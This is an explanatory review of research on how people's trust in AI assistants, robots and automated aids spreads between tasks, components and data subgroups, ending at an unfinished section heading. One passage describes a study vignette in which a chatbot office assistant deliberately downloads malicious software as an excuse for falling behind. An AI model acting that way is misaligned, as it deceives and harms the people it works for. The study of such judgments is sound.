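# How trust in machine learning systems carries over between tasks and between data subgroups

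## Trust, reliance and uneven accuracy

A machine learning system is a computer program that has learned from examples how to produce its outputs, instead of following rules written by a programmer. It can be very accurate at one kind of work and much less so at another. Its users form an impression of how good it is, partly from the work they have seen it do. Carryover is the influence of that impression on how much they trust the system with other tasks or other kinds of input.

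In an invented example, a caseworker at a housing advice office uses an AI assistant to summarise letters from tenants. She checks a hundred summaries against the letters and finds that 95 are right. She then asks the assistant to work out each tenant's deadline for appealing against eviction from the same letters. Only 60 in a hundred of these dates are right, but they are written as fluently as the summaries, and she copies them into the files. Some months later, the office starts to serve a district where a few tenants write in Somali. She asks for summaries again, which she knows the assistant does well, but it gets only 75 in a hundred right for the Somali letters.

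She changed the task when she asked for deadlines. With the Somali letters, she made the same request about a different kind of letter. Letters in one language form a subgroup, a part of the data on which one can measure accuracy separately. Her trust came from English summaries and was too high in both cases.

### Attitude and behaviour

Much of the vocabulary for describing her mistake comes from research on pilots, ship crews and factory operators. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research and defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". It defined reliance as a behaviour. With an AI assistant, that behaviour includes accepting the output, delegating work to the system or overriding it.

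Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The caseworker believes that the assistant reads letters accurately, so she trusts it, intends to use its dates, and then uses them. Each link can fail. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance without changing trust.

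*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes performance trust, the expectation that a system will perform well, from moral trust, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. The caseworker's problem is one of performance trust. Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for machines at all, arguing that a machine has no good will, so people can rely on it but not trust it. Everett and colleagues answer that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not the philosophers are right. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

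*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Lee and See used the older terms misuse and disuse for much the same failures. They illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours. For disuse, they describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

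Over-reliance is an awkward measure of judgment because it can only be counted once the right answer is known. If the caseworker accepts all hundred English summaries, she over-relies five times, but accepting them all may still be her best policy if checking every letter would take a week. Raees and Papangelis are stricter. They regard accepting everything from a highly accurate system as mere compliance, and hold that appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect. People can only do that if they have some clue to where the errors are, such as the kind of task or the kind of case.

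### How researchers measure trust and reliance

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask for a rating. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, which McGrath and colleagues validated for current AI applications, and a three-item short form that predicted whether people intended to rely on a system. Rating scales have two weaknesses here. Everett and colleagues point out that a widely used scale includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity", so people with the same score may believe different things. A rating also has no natural unit, so someone who gives an assistant 8 out of 10 does not necessarily expect 80% of its answers to be right.

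Researchers can avoid the second weakness by asking a person for the probability that the system will answer the next question correctly. They can compare the reply directly with the system's accuracy. They can also ask twice, before and after showing the person the system's answer to a different question. The difference between the first reply (the prior belief) and the second (the posterior belief) directly measures carryover.

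To measure reliance, most experimenters let people decide first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this procedure. It yields an agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the advice, and a switch fraction, the share that people changed after seeing it. Neither fraction accounts for whether the advice was right. Suppose that two caseworkers each receive the hundred appeal deadlines, 60 right and 40 wrong, and each accepts 60 of them, for an agreement fraction of 60%. The first accepts all 60 right ones and no wrong ones. The second accepts 30 right ones and 30 wrong ones, and so over-relies on three quarters of the wrong dates and under-relies on half of the right ones.

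A finer pair of measures uses only the cases in which the person and the AI start out with different answers and one of them is right:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who began with a wrong answer switches to the AI's correct one.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who began with the right answer keeps it against incorrect advice.

The choice of measure changes what counts as a mistake. If the caseworker first guesses 14 days, the assistant also answers 14, and the true limit is 21, a plain count records over-reliance. The finer measures exclude the case because the advice didn't change her answer. Ten of the 22 studies used the plain approach and ten the finer one, so their results are hard to compare. The two-step procedure asks people to give their own answer before they see any advice, whereas the caseworker went straight to the assistant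 for her dates.

Delegation is closer to her situation, since a person who delegates hands over the work without trying it first. Surveys give a rough picture of which work people hand over. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), developers who work with AI use it mainly to generate code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%), and far less to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems (20%). The figures don't show whether developers expect more errors in live systems or only fear the errors more.

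In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for access to an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 for success. The experiment used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, in which the price is set at random and a participant buys at that price if it is no higher than their bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than access is worth to them. For a person who is indifferent to risk, a maximum bid of $0.25 implies a belief that success with the tool has a probability of one half, since 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.25. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used a trust game as its behavioural measure. Participants chose how many of 100 points to send to an AI, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the AI decided how much to return. The game tests whether people expect an AI to share, which has little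 to do with accuracy. Everett and colleagues also doubt that it suits AI systems, which are unlikely to value money as people do.

### When the measures disagree

Some results suggest that trust largely determines reliance, in which case it would hardly matter which one a researcher measured. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave laypeople science questions and doctors diagnostic cases, 30 problems each, with advice from a simulated AI. After every problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer more often if their last trust rating was higher, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). Doctors accepted 26% of wrong AI diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was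 low and 40% otherwise.

Those correlations make the rating scale look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers pooled all interactions at each trust level and correlated the averages, which removes most of the variation between individuals. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, the correlation between participants' trust and their agreement with the AI was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Within the experimental groups, the correlation was negative, at −0.35 in two groups and a statistically insignificant −0.17 in another. This can happen when groups with higher average trust also have higher average agreement, but the more trusting people within each group agree less. A researcher with only the trust ratings would have expected the more trusting people in those groups to agree more with the AI, when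 they tended to agree less.

People also rely on systems they say they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who thought poorly of AI's accuracy but used it constantly. The students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. One called AI terrible at mathematics but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Eight students are too few to show much about students in general, but it is plausible that these students used AI for its convenience and privacy, which better accuracy would not have changed.

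The same split appears on a large scale among programmers. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, but only 6.6% said they trusted it for many tasks including important work decisions. The largest group, 48%, trusted it when they could easily verify the output. Stack Overflow added up all the answers that expressed some trust, got 87%, and reported a huge increase on the year before. The change in wording probably explains a good part of that increase. In the 2025 survey, as ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reported, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. The 2026 question let people specify when they trusted AI, and a person who distrusts a tool in general can still trust it for work that is easy to check.

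Researchers cannot settle such questions from records of deployed systems alone. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that researchers studying chatbot conversations can read what users write next but mostly cannot observe what users privately believe or later decide.

### Calibration, resolution and functional specificity

Lee and See described three ways trust can match or fail to match a system's abilities, and each is easiest to see when trust is stated as a probability.

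Calibration is the match between trust and capability. If the assistant gets 60% of deadlines right and the caseworker expects 60%, her trust is well calibrated. Lee and See call it overtrust if she expects 95% and distrust if she expects 40%.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose that three assistants get 60%, 75% and 90% of deadlines right, and a user expects 74%, 75% and 76%. The user's average is right, but the resolution is poor because the expectations span only 2 points while the assistants' accuracy spans 30. Another user expects 40%, 55% and 70%. Each figure is 20 points too low, so the calibration is bad, but the resolution is good, and this user would readily pick the best assistant.

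Functional specificity is the degree to which trust differs between a system's separate functions. With low functional specificity, a person has one impression of the whole system and applies it to everything the system does. Suppose that the caseworker also has the assistant draft replies, and that she uses its three functions equally often:

| Function | Accuracy | Trust with one overall impression | Trust by function |
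|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising letters | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| Drafting replies | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Working out deadlines | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 78% |

With a single impression of 80%, she is right about the assistant's average accuracy but wrong about its accuracy on every function. She will spend time checking summaries that hardly need it and accept deadlines she should check. With separate impressions, her average is slightly off, but each estimate is within 5 points of the true figure, and she knows which outputs to check. A researcher who asked only how much she trusted the assistant overall would prefer the single impression.

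Some people may start out with little specificity because of their beliefs about machines in general. According to Alarcon and Capiola's *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, such beliefs matter most when a person knows little about the particular system. One of them is all-or-none thinking, the belief that people should stop using a machine once it makes an error. A caseworker who thought this way would stop using the summaries after the first wrong deadline.

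### Changes of task and changes of subgroup

When users change tasks, they usually have to type a different request or press a different button, which may make them wonder whether the system can do the new task too. People do distinguish between uses of AI when each has a name. In a survey of 48,340 people that Everett and colleagues cite, respondents were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than generative AI or AI in human resources. A general-purpose assistant does everything in one window, without separate names. The caseworker could still have noticed that giving a deadline and writing a summary are different tasks. Whether her good experience with one should affect her trust in the other depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated.

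She has much less to notice when the subgroup changes. She makes the same request in the same words, and the summary of a Somali letter has the same length, layout and tone as any other. Functional specificity would not have helped her, because the function has not changed. The nearest idea in Lee and See is temporal specificity, which includes how well trust follows changes in context that affect what the automation can do. But a person can follow such a change only if she sees it and knows that it matters.

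A change of task is not always easy to distinguish from a change of subgroup. Summarising a Somali letter in English, for example, could count as a different task from summarising an English one because it involves translation. For the study of trust, it is useful to treat the change as one of subgroup if the user would make the same request in both cases and think of it as the same job, whatever the model has to do to produce the answer.

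Experience corrects this kind of mistake slowly. If the caseworker does not read Somali, she cannot check the summaries most likely to be wrong. If she does, she still sees few Somali letters, and the errors in their summaries are mixed in with occasional errors in the English ones, so she would have to sort the mistakes by language to see a pattern. The Somali errors also barely change overall accuracy, which averages over both languages. If the Somali summaries are 75% accurate and errors are independent, about one caseworker in ten (0.75 to the eighth power) would find nothing wrong in her first eight, even if she checked every one.

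## Robots and cockpit aids: trust that spreads with similarity

Researchers measured how trust carries over between robot tasks and between cockpit instruments before they measured it for AI assistants. Roboticists showed people a robot doing one task and asked how much they would trust it with another. Psychologists who study pilots and drone operators put a faulty instrument among accurate ones and recorded whether operators also relied less on the accurate ones.

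### Watching a robot succeed or fail

Soh, Pan and colleagues (2018) first reported the main robot experiment in *The Transfer of Human Trust in Robot Capabilities across Tasks*, and Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) described it more fully in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*. The researchers recruited 32 people on a university campus and ran the same procedure in two settings. In a laboratory that resembled a studio apartment, participants watched a one-armed Fetch research robot pick up objects or move around the room. In a virtual-reality simulator, they sat behind the wheel of an autonomous car while it parked, changed lanes and crossed junctions.

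Each setting had twelve tasks in two categories. The household robot either picked up and placed things (a soda bottle, an apple, a glass cup) or navigated (to the table, around obstacles, behind a walking person). Participants first sorted the twelve tasks into four equal groups by category and difficulty, so the experimenters could use each person's own view of which tasks were similar and which were hard. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that they trusted the robot to complete each of three tasks.

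Next, participants watched the robot attempt two tasks from a single group. The experimenters had programmed it to succeed at both or fail at both. A failing robot missed its grasp or went to the wrong place, and a failing car stopped outside the parking space or drove off the road. Participants then rated the same three tasks again. One matched the demonstrations in both category and difficulty, one only in category, and one only in difficulty.

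Trust spread mostly to similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, participants' trust in a task from the same category differed from their trust in the task they had watched by an average of 0.28 points. For a task from the other category, the average difference was 1.78 points. Trust ratings for tasks in the same category also changed more between the two questionnaires than ratings for tasks in the other category.

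Ratings in the other category also changed, and Soh and colleagues take this as evidence that some trust carries over between categories. The evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, so a participant who wavered between ratings of 4 and 5 would add to the apparent effect.

After a success, trust spread more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. Among people who had watched the simulated car succeed, trust in an easier task differed by 1.25 points from trust in the task they had seen, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. People who had seen the robot do something hard believed it could do something easy, but an easy success did little to persuade people that it could do a hard task. After a failure, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks, though this pattern was not statistically significant. One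 participant reasoned that a robot that couldn't get around a stationary object would not manage to follow a moving one.

Participants also completed a standard questionnaire about their trust in the robot as a whole. Their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks that matched the demonstrations in both category and difficulty, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks from a different category. Overall trust therefore accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in the second case. This is fairly high functional specificity for people who had known the robot for about an hour at most.

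The experimenters scripted the robot's performance, so the experiment shows how people extend their trust but not whether they are right to. The participants also had nothing at stake. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) came closer to measuring reliance by asking people to choose, in simulations, whether to hand a new task to a robot. Their choices depended on their overall trust, but also on what they thought the robot could do and was trying to do.

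### A model of trust over many tasks

Earlier mathematical models of trust in robots mostly represented trust as a single number that rose after a success and fell after a failure. Soh and colleagues replaced the number with a function, τ(x), which gives a level of trust between 0 and 1 for any task x. Such a model needs a way to express how similar two tasks are and a rule for updating trust in every task after the robot attempts one.

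The model starts from a short description of the task, such as "Pick and place a glass cup". Each word has a ready-made list of 50 numbers, called a word vector, and words that people use in similar contexts have similar lists. The model averages the lists and projects the result into a three-dimensional space. It learns this projection from participants' ratings, so tasks that people treat alike end up close together.

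A formula called a kernel turns the distance d between two tasks into a similarity:

k(x, x′) = exp(−d²)

Two identical tasks have a similarity of 1. At a distance of 0.47 the similarity is 0.8, and at 1.27 it is 0.2.

Every task also has a hidden score, which is high if the person expects the robot to succeed. The person is unsure of the score, so the model stores an average μ and a variance v for each task. Scores of similar tasks tend to be high or low together, to the extent that the kernel specifies. Statisticians call a set of linked scores like this a Gaussian process. If random variation in the robot's performance has a variance of 1, trust in a task is

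τ = Φ(μ / √(1 + v))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts any number into a probability. A score of 0 gives a probability of one half.

Suppose someone is about to watch a robot pick up a bottle, and must later decide whether to let it pick up a can of crisps. The similarity of the two tasks is 0.8. Both scores start with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so trust in the robot is 50% for each task. When the robot picks up the bottle, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, raises the bottle's average score to 0.56 and reduces its variance to 0.68. Trust in the robot to pick up the bottle is now Φ(0.56 / √1.68), or 67%.

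The can's average score rises by 0.8 times as much, to 0.45, and its variance falls to 0.80. Trust with the can becomes Φ(0.45 / √1.80), or 63%, although the robot has not touched it. Following a person across the room, with a similarity of only 0.2, gains very little:

| Task | Similarity to the bottle task | Trust before | Trust after a success with the bottle | Trust after a failure with the bottle |
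|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the bottle | 1 | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Picking up the can | 0.8 | 50% | 63% | 37% |
| Following a person | 0.2 | 50% | 53% | 47% |

In the model so far, a success with the can would raise trust with the bottle by exactly as much as a success with the bottle would raise trust with the can. Participants did not behave this way when tasks differed in difficulty, so Soh and colleagues let trust start at different levels for different tasks. In one version, the average starting trust depends on the task. In another, the model begins as if the person had already seen a robot succeed at some things and fail at others.

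Different starting levels are enough to produce the lopsided pattern. For example, an easy task might have a starting average of 1 and a hard one −1, again with a similarity of 0.8. Trust then starts at 76% for the easy task and 24% for the hard one. If the robot succeeds at the hard task, trust in the easy one rises to 90%. If it succeeds at the easy task, trust in the hard one rises only to 29%, because the person expected that success and learns little from it.

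### Predicting the ratings of new people and new tasks

Soh and colleagues also built a neural version, which does not assume that people follow Bayes' rule. It uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of its inputs, to summarise the successes and failures a person has seen. The network learns from the data how to adjust trust after each one. A hybrid version keeps the Bayesian update and adds a correction from a small neural network.

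They first trained the models on 90% of the participants and predicted the ratings of the rest. They then tested the models by leaving out all ratings of one task at a time. For comparison, they included a model with a single trust number for all tasks and one in which trust never changed. The table gives the average error on a trust scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
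|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Neural | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Gaussian process with earlier experience built in | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Gaussian process with one starting level | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Single trust number | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in every column. Its error of about 0.16 corresponds to roughly one point on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 points for the single number, whose error was about 0.20. The improvement is modest, and not all of it comes from similarity. For new people in the driving simulator, the Gaussian process with one starting level and the single number both had an error of 0.208. The error fell only when the model could give tasks different starting levels. The tests also included ratings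 that participants gave before any demonstration, so part of the advantage comes from predicting that people expect some tasks to be harder for a robot, which isn't carryover.

The hybrid's better predictions suggest that people do not update their trust exactly by Bayes' rule. Its neural correction was sometimes large where the Bayesian change was close to zero. But the predictions got worse when Soh and colleagues removed the Bayesian part, possibly because 32 people provide too little data for a network to learn the whole rule.

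Word vectors are also a crude substitute for a person's sense of which tasks are alike. After the robot avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model sensibly predicted trust of 0.86 in "Go to the table" and 0.61 in "Pick up a banana". But it also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". The vectors placed that task near other navigation tasks and contained no information about what a household robot can physically do.

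### One faulty gauge among accurate ones

The people in the robot experiment had to judge tasks they had not seen the robot attempt, so they had to rely mostly on similarity. An operator who watches several instruments side by side has direct evidence about each. Component-specific trust means judging each instrument by its own record, while system-wide trust means applying one judgment to all of them. System-wide trust therefore has low functional specificity.

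Early evidence favoured component-specific trust. In 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray published experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could control each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to automation, and one subsystem sometimes failed. Trust in that subsystem could change without affecting trust in the other two, as Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) recount in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*.

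Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found the opposite. Their 36 participants steered a simulated drone in a tracking task while monitoring two gauges for system failures. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience with both aids into one perceived reliability for the whole system instead of judging each aid separately. Later studies usually cite Keller and Rice's journal article on system-wide trust, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, report that the aids in that study were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable and that participants could agree with the aids' advice or ignore it.

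With only two gauges, one faulty aid makes up half of the system, so a low opinion of the whole system is fairly accurate. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, therefore used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. They also gave participants information and feedback about the aids. This improved task performance, but how often participants agreed with each aid still showed largely system-wide trust.

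Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark increased the number of gauges to eight in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). One aid was either perfect or 70% reliable, and the faulty version either gave false alarms or missed real failures. In a conference paper on an experiment with the same layout, *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) report that both kinds of error reduced dependence on the seven perfect aids. False alarms reduced participants' willingness to act on the perfect aids' warnings, and to accept their silence as a sign that nothing had failed, more than misses did.

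Simple averaging may not explain this. If one aid is 70% reliable and the rest are perfect, average reliability is 85% with two aids, 92.5% with four and 96.25% with eight. An operator who treated eight aids as a single system and kept an accurate count would therefore underrate each perfect aid by less than four percentage points. Contagion that is still measurable with eight gauges suggests that participants gave the faulty aid more weight than the others, perhaps because false alarms are easier to notice and remember than a gauge working normally.

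Excess distrust makes people spend more time checking automation. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016), participants supervised four simulated drones that automatically identified targets as friendly or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate and participants received information about performance, they made more mistakes, checked the drones' identifications more often and spent longer on the checks. They also rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, although these were right every time.

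Rice and colleagues found a similar loss of trust in people who only read about a failure. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the mishap, and to rate their trust in the masks' automation, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat video monitor. Another 120 people imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on with the tank nearly full, or the same car without the fault, and rated their trust in five of its devices. Trust was lower after the failure in both studies, and the failure accounted for about a third of the variation in overall trust not explained by other factors. That figure includes trust in the device that failed, so it overstates the loss of trust in the others. People who reported strong negative feelings when automation fails lost more trust in the devices that still worked.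 Age, gender, income and familiarity with automation did not predict the loss.

The imaginary passengers were less clearly mistaken. A faulty oxygen-mask system could be a sign of poor maintenance, and the same mechanics may look after the landing gear. In the gauge experiments, the researchers set each aid's reliability separately, so one aid's errors gave no information about another's. Distrust should spread between components that share a cause of failure, but users often cannot tell which ones do.

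### Attempts to keep trust component-specific

Feedback had not stopped trust from spreading between components, so researchers tried to make the components easier to tell apart. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues. Half of the participants supervised four drones that looked alike, and half supervised four that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Trust was system-wide in both groups. The participants presumably noticed the differences but still thought of the drones as the same kind of machine.

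Lopez and colleagues had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had one with a different name and voice in each room. The automation worked in every room for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, it failed 40% of the time in the living room but never in the other rooms. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each phase.

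With one voice, average trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21, and average trust in the other three rooms rose from 46 to 65. With four voices, trust in the living room fell from 45 to 24, while trust in the other rooms changed little, from 45 to 42. Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices made trust specific to each component, since a fault in one room left trust in the others unchanged.

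The students with one voice did better, however, on calibration and resolution. The other three rooms worked perfectly throughout, so a rating of 65 was more accurate than 42. These students also rated the good rooms 44 points above the bad one, compared with 18 points for students with four voices. Lopez and colleagues consider this reading but prefer their own because the ratings changed while the rooms' reliability did not. Yet the students had seen many more successes by the second rating, which is a good reason to trust a system more, though it is odd that only one group did. The voices also made no significant difference to how often students used the automation.

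Working conditions may explain why the pasteurisation and gauge experiments had different results. Lopez and colleagues note that many studies that found system-wide trust put participants under time pressure or gave them a second task, which leaves little attention for tracking each component separately. Most also lasted about an hour. Lee and Moray's participants and those in a third study worked over several days, and these are among the few experiments that found component-specific trust. No one had yet tested whether system-wide trust fades with longer use.

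### Spillover between separate AI systems

Trust can also spread between systems that have nothing in common except being AI. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) sets out a survey experiment on whether aversion to one algorithm spills over to others. For *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 people read about an office assistant, human or chatbot, that either followed standard procedure or deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work. Those who read about the malicious software thought worse of the assistant's morals and of all assistants of its kind, and the spillover was about the same for humans and chatbots. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and readers judged "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". One bad AI still lowered opinions of all AIs, but one bad human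 no longer lowered opinions of all humans. These are moral judgments, and a person may think a system is unscrupulous but accurate. The paper also describes work by Longoni and colleagues that is closer to performance trust. In 13 experiments with over 3,000 people, an AI's mistakes in a government welfare programme damaged opinions of other AIs more than an official's mistakes damaged opinions of other officials. By contrast, McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes money games in which people's trust did not fall even after an algorithm kept everything they had sent it. Roberts, a researcher on that project, explains that people don't lump AI agents together because they don't see the games as social. The players may also have assumed that an algorithm that kept the money was following its rules, whereas a wrong welfare decision is plainly a failure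 at the job.

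## One assistant for grammar, travel and image questions

The same chatbot can correct an essay, plan a trip and answer questions about a photograph. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people's expectations of such an assistant carry over from one task to the next. They asked people to state those expectations as probabilities, so the carryover they found can be compared with the amount a reasonable person would show.

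### Thirty questions with a scripted assistant

In the study, 240 adults in the United States worked through three tasks with one simulated assistant. In the grammar task, participants decided whether a sentence was correct. In the travel task, they planned a one-day itinerary from supplied information. In the third, called visual question answering, they used everyday knowledge to answer questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions, for a total of 7,200 trials.

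The researchers scripted the assistant to answer 30% of the grammar questions correctly, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the image questions. They chose these figures to follow the rough order of difficulty for language models, but the figures do not measure any real system. Because the questions were yes-or-no, a participant who guessed on grammar would on average have done better than one who delegated to the assistant.

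Participants did the tasks in one of six orders, assigned at random, so each task came first, second and third equally often. But the assistant's accuracy was fixed for each task, and no participant used one that was good at grammar. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the effect of seeing many wrong answers from the effect of having just done grammar.

Before each task, participants estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next question right. They also gave two counterfactual beliefs, which were their estimates for the question after that if the AI got the next one right and if it got it wrong. On every trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and their own if they had given one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial. They therefore learned how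 the AI had done even when they had not delegated to it, feedback that users of real assistants often lack.

### Half a step after each answer

Biswas and colleagues used the counterfactual beliefs to calculate how much each participant should revise their expectation after each answer. Their benchmark, the Beta-Binomial model, treats an expectation as a tally of imaginary past answers. A person who expects 60% of answers to be right might be thinking as if she had already seen six right and four wrong, or sixty right and forty wrong. One new answer would shift her expectation more with the smaller tally, so the size of the tally, n₀, measures how firmly she holds her belief.

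Her counterfactual beliefs reveal that size, because the gap between them should equal 1/(n₀ + 1). Suppose she expects 60%, and says she would expect 64% after a right answer and 55% after a wrong one. The gap is 9 points, so n₀ is about 10, which means six imaginary right answers and four wrong ones. Each real answer then adds one to the tally:

- After a right answer, she should expect (6 + 1) / (10 + 1) = 63.6%.
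- After a wrong answer, she should expect 6 / (10 + 1) = 54.5%.

On average, participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they would have under Bayes' rule. A half-sized step after a right answer would take her from 60% to 61.8%. After the whole grammar task, with three right answers in ten, she would end at (6 + 3) / (10 + 10) = 45% under Bayes' rule and at 52.5% with half-sized steps. Even under Bayes' rule, she would end well above the true 30%, because ten answers are not enough to outweigh a fairly firm initial belief.

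The estimated rate was 0.52 of the Bayesian step when the researchers used only the most coherent counterfactual answers, and 0.47 to 0.49 under looser rules. The strict rule kept only 3,430 of the 7,200 updates because many participants gave answers that didn't fit any tally, such as expecting more of the AI after an error than before it. Participants whose answers did make sense revised their beliefs about half as much as those answers implied they would.

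Psychologists call this conservatism. According to *Conservative Updating* (2021), studies have repeatedly found it since Phillips and Edwards's work in 1966, and one can model it as a mixture of the prior belief and the Bayesian posterior. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) found that people were more conservative when they were confident in their prior. But in the data of *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), more people overreacted to new evidence than underreacted. The title of *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) states a more specific pattern. A single right or wrong answer is weak evidence about an assistant's accuracy, so by that pattern participants should have overreacted to it.

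The average rate may hide what individual participants did. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change after feedback. Among those that did, the slope was 0.949, close to the Bayesian value of 1. An average of one half can arise if everyone updates by half the Bayesian amount, or if people make the full update about half the time and otherwise do not move the slider.

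The second description is closer, but it makes participants look more exact than they were. The average change over all reports was 4 points. Since only a third of the reports changed, those must have changed by about 12 points on average, whereas one answer would have shifted the person in the example by 4 to 6. Biswas and colleagues point out that an unchanged report does not prove an unchanged belief, since a person may round to the nearest ten or not bother to record a small change.

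Participants changed their reports more often when the feedback contradicted their belief. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) found something similar in a different task. Its 377 participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21, received an AI's recommendation and judged again. On average, participants who already put the chance above about 62% did not change their estimate when the AI also said "over 21", although an informative recommendation should have made them a little surer. They were paid for accurate beliefs, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole reason beliefs don't change. However, they were judging faces rather than the AI's accuracy.

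In the three-task experiment, participants who never changed a report were wrong about the AI's accuracy by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task. The other participants' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

### Beliefs at the start of the next task

To measure carryover, Biswas and colleagues compared each participant's belief at the end of one task with their prior for the next task. Each participant changed tasks twice, which gave 480 comparisons. In the main analysis, a final belief 10 points higher was associated with a prior 3.0 points higher (slope 0.296). A simpler analysis that pooled all participants gave 4.3 points (slope 0.432).

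Participants' prior expectations of the AI depended very little on what the next task was. Among participants who finished the previous task with equal beliefs about the AI, expectations were 2.5 points lower before the image questions than before grammar, and 0.5 points lower before travel than before grammar. Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI's true accuracy differed by up to 60 points between tasks, so participants' trust had almost no functional specificity when they began a new task.

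Another of the paper's analyses seems to contradict this, but its result may reflect the tasks people had just left rather than the ones they were starting. Biswas and colleagues subtracted each final belief from the prior that followed it. The change was 7.4 points more favourable for people moving to travel than for people moving to grammar, and 9.0 points more favourable for people moving to images. They describe these differences as upward adjustments for travel and images. People who moved to grammar had just left tasks with an average accuracy of 75%, while people who moved to images had left tasks that averaged 45%. If people drift back towards their usual level of expectation, their expectations will fall after the more accurate tasks and rise after the less accurate ones, whatever they think of the new task.

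### How much carryover is reasonable

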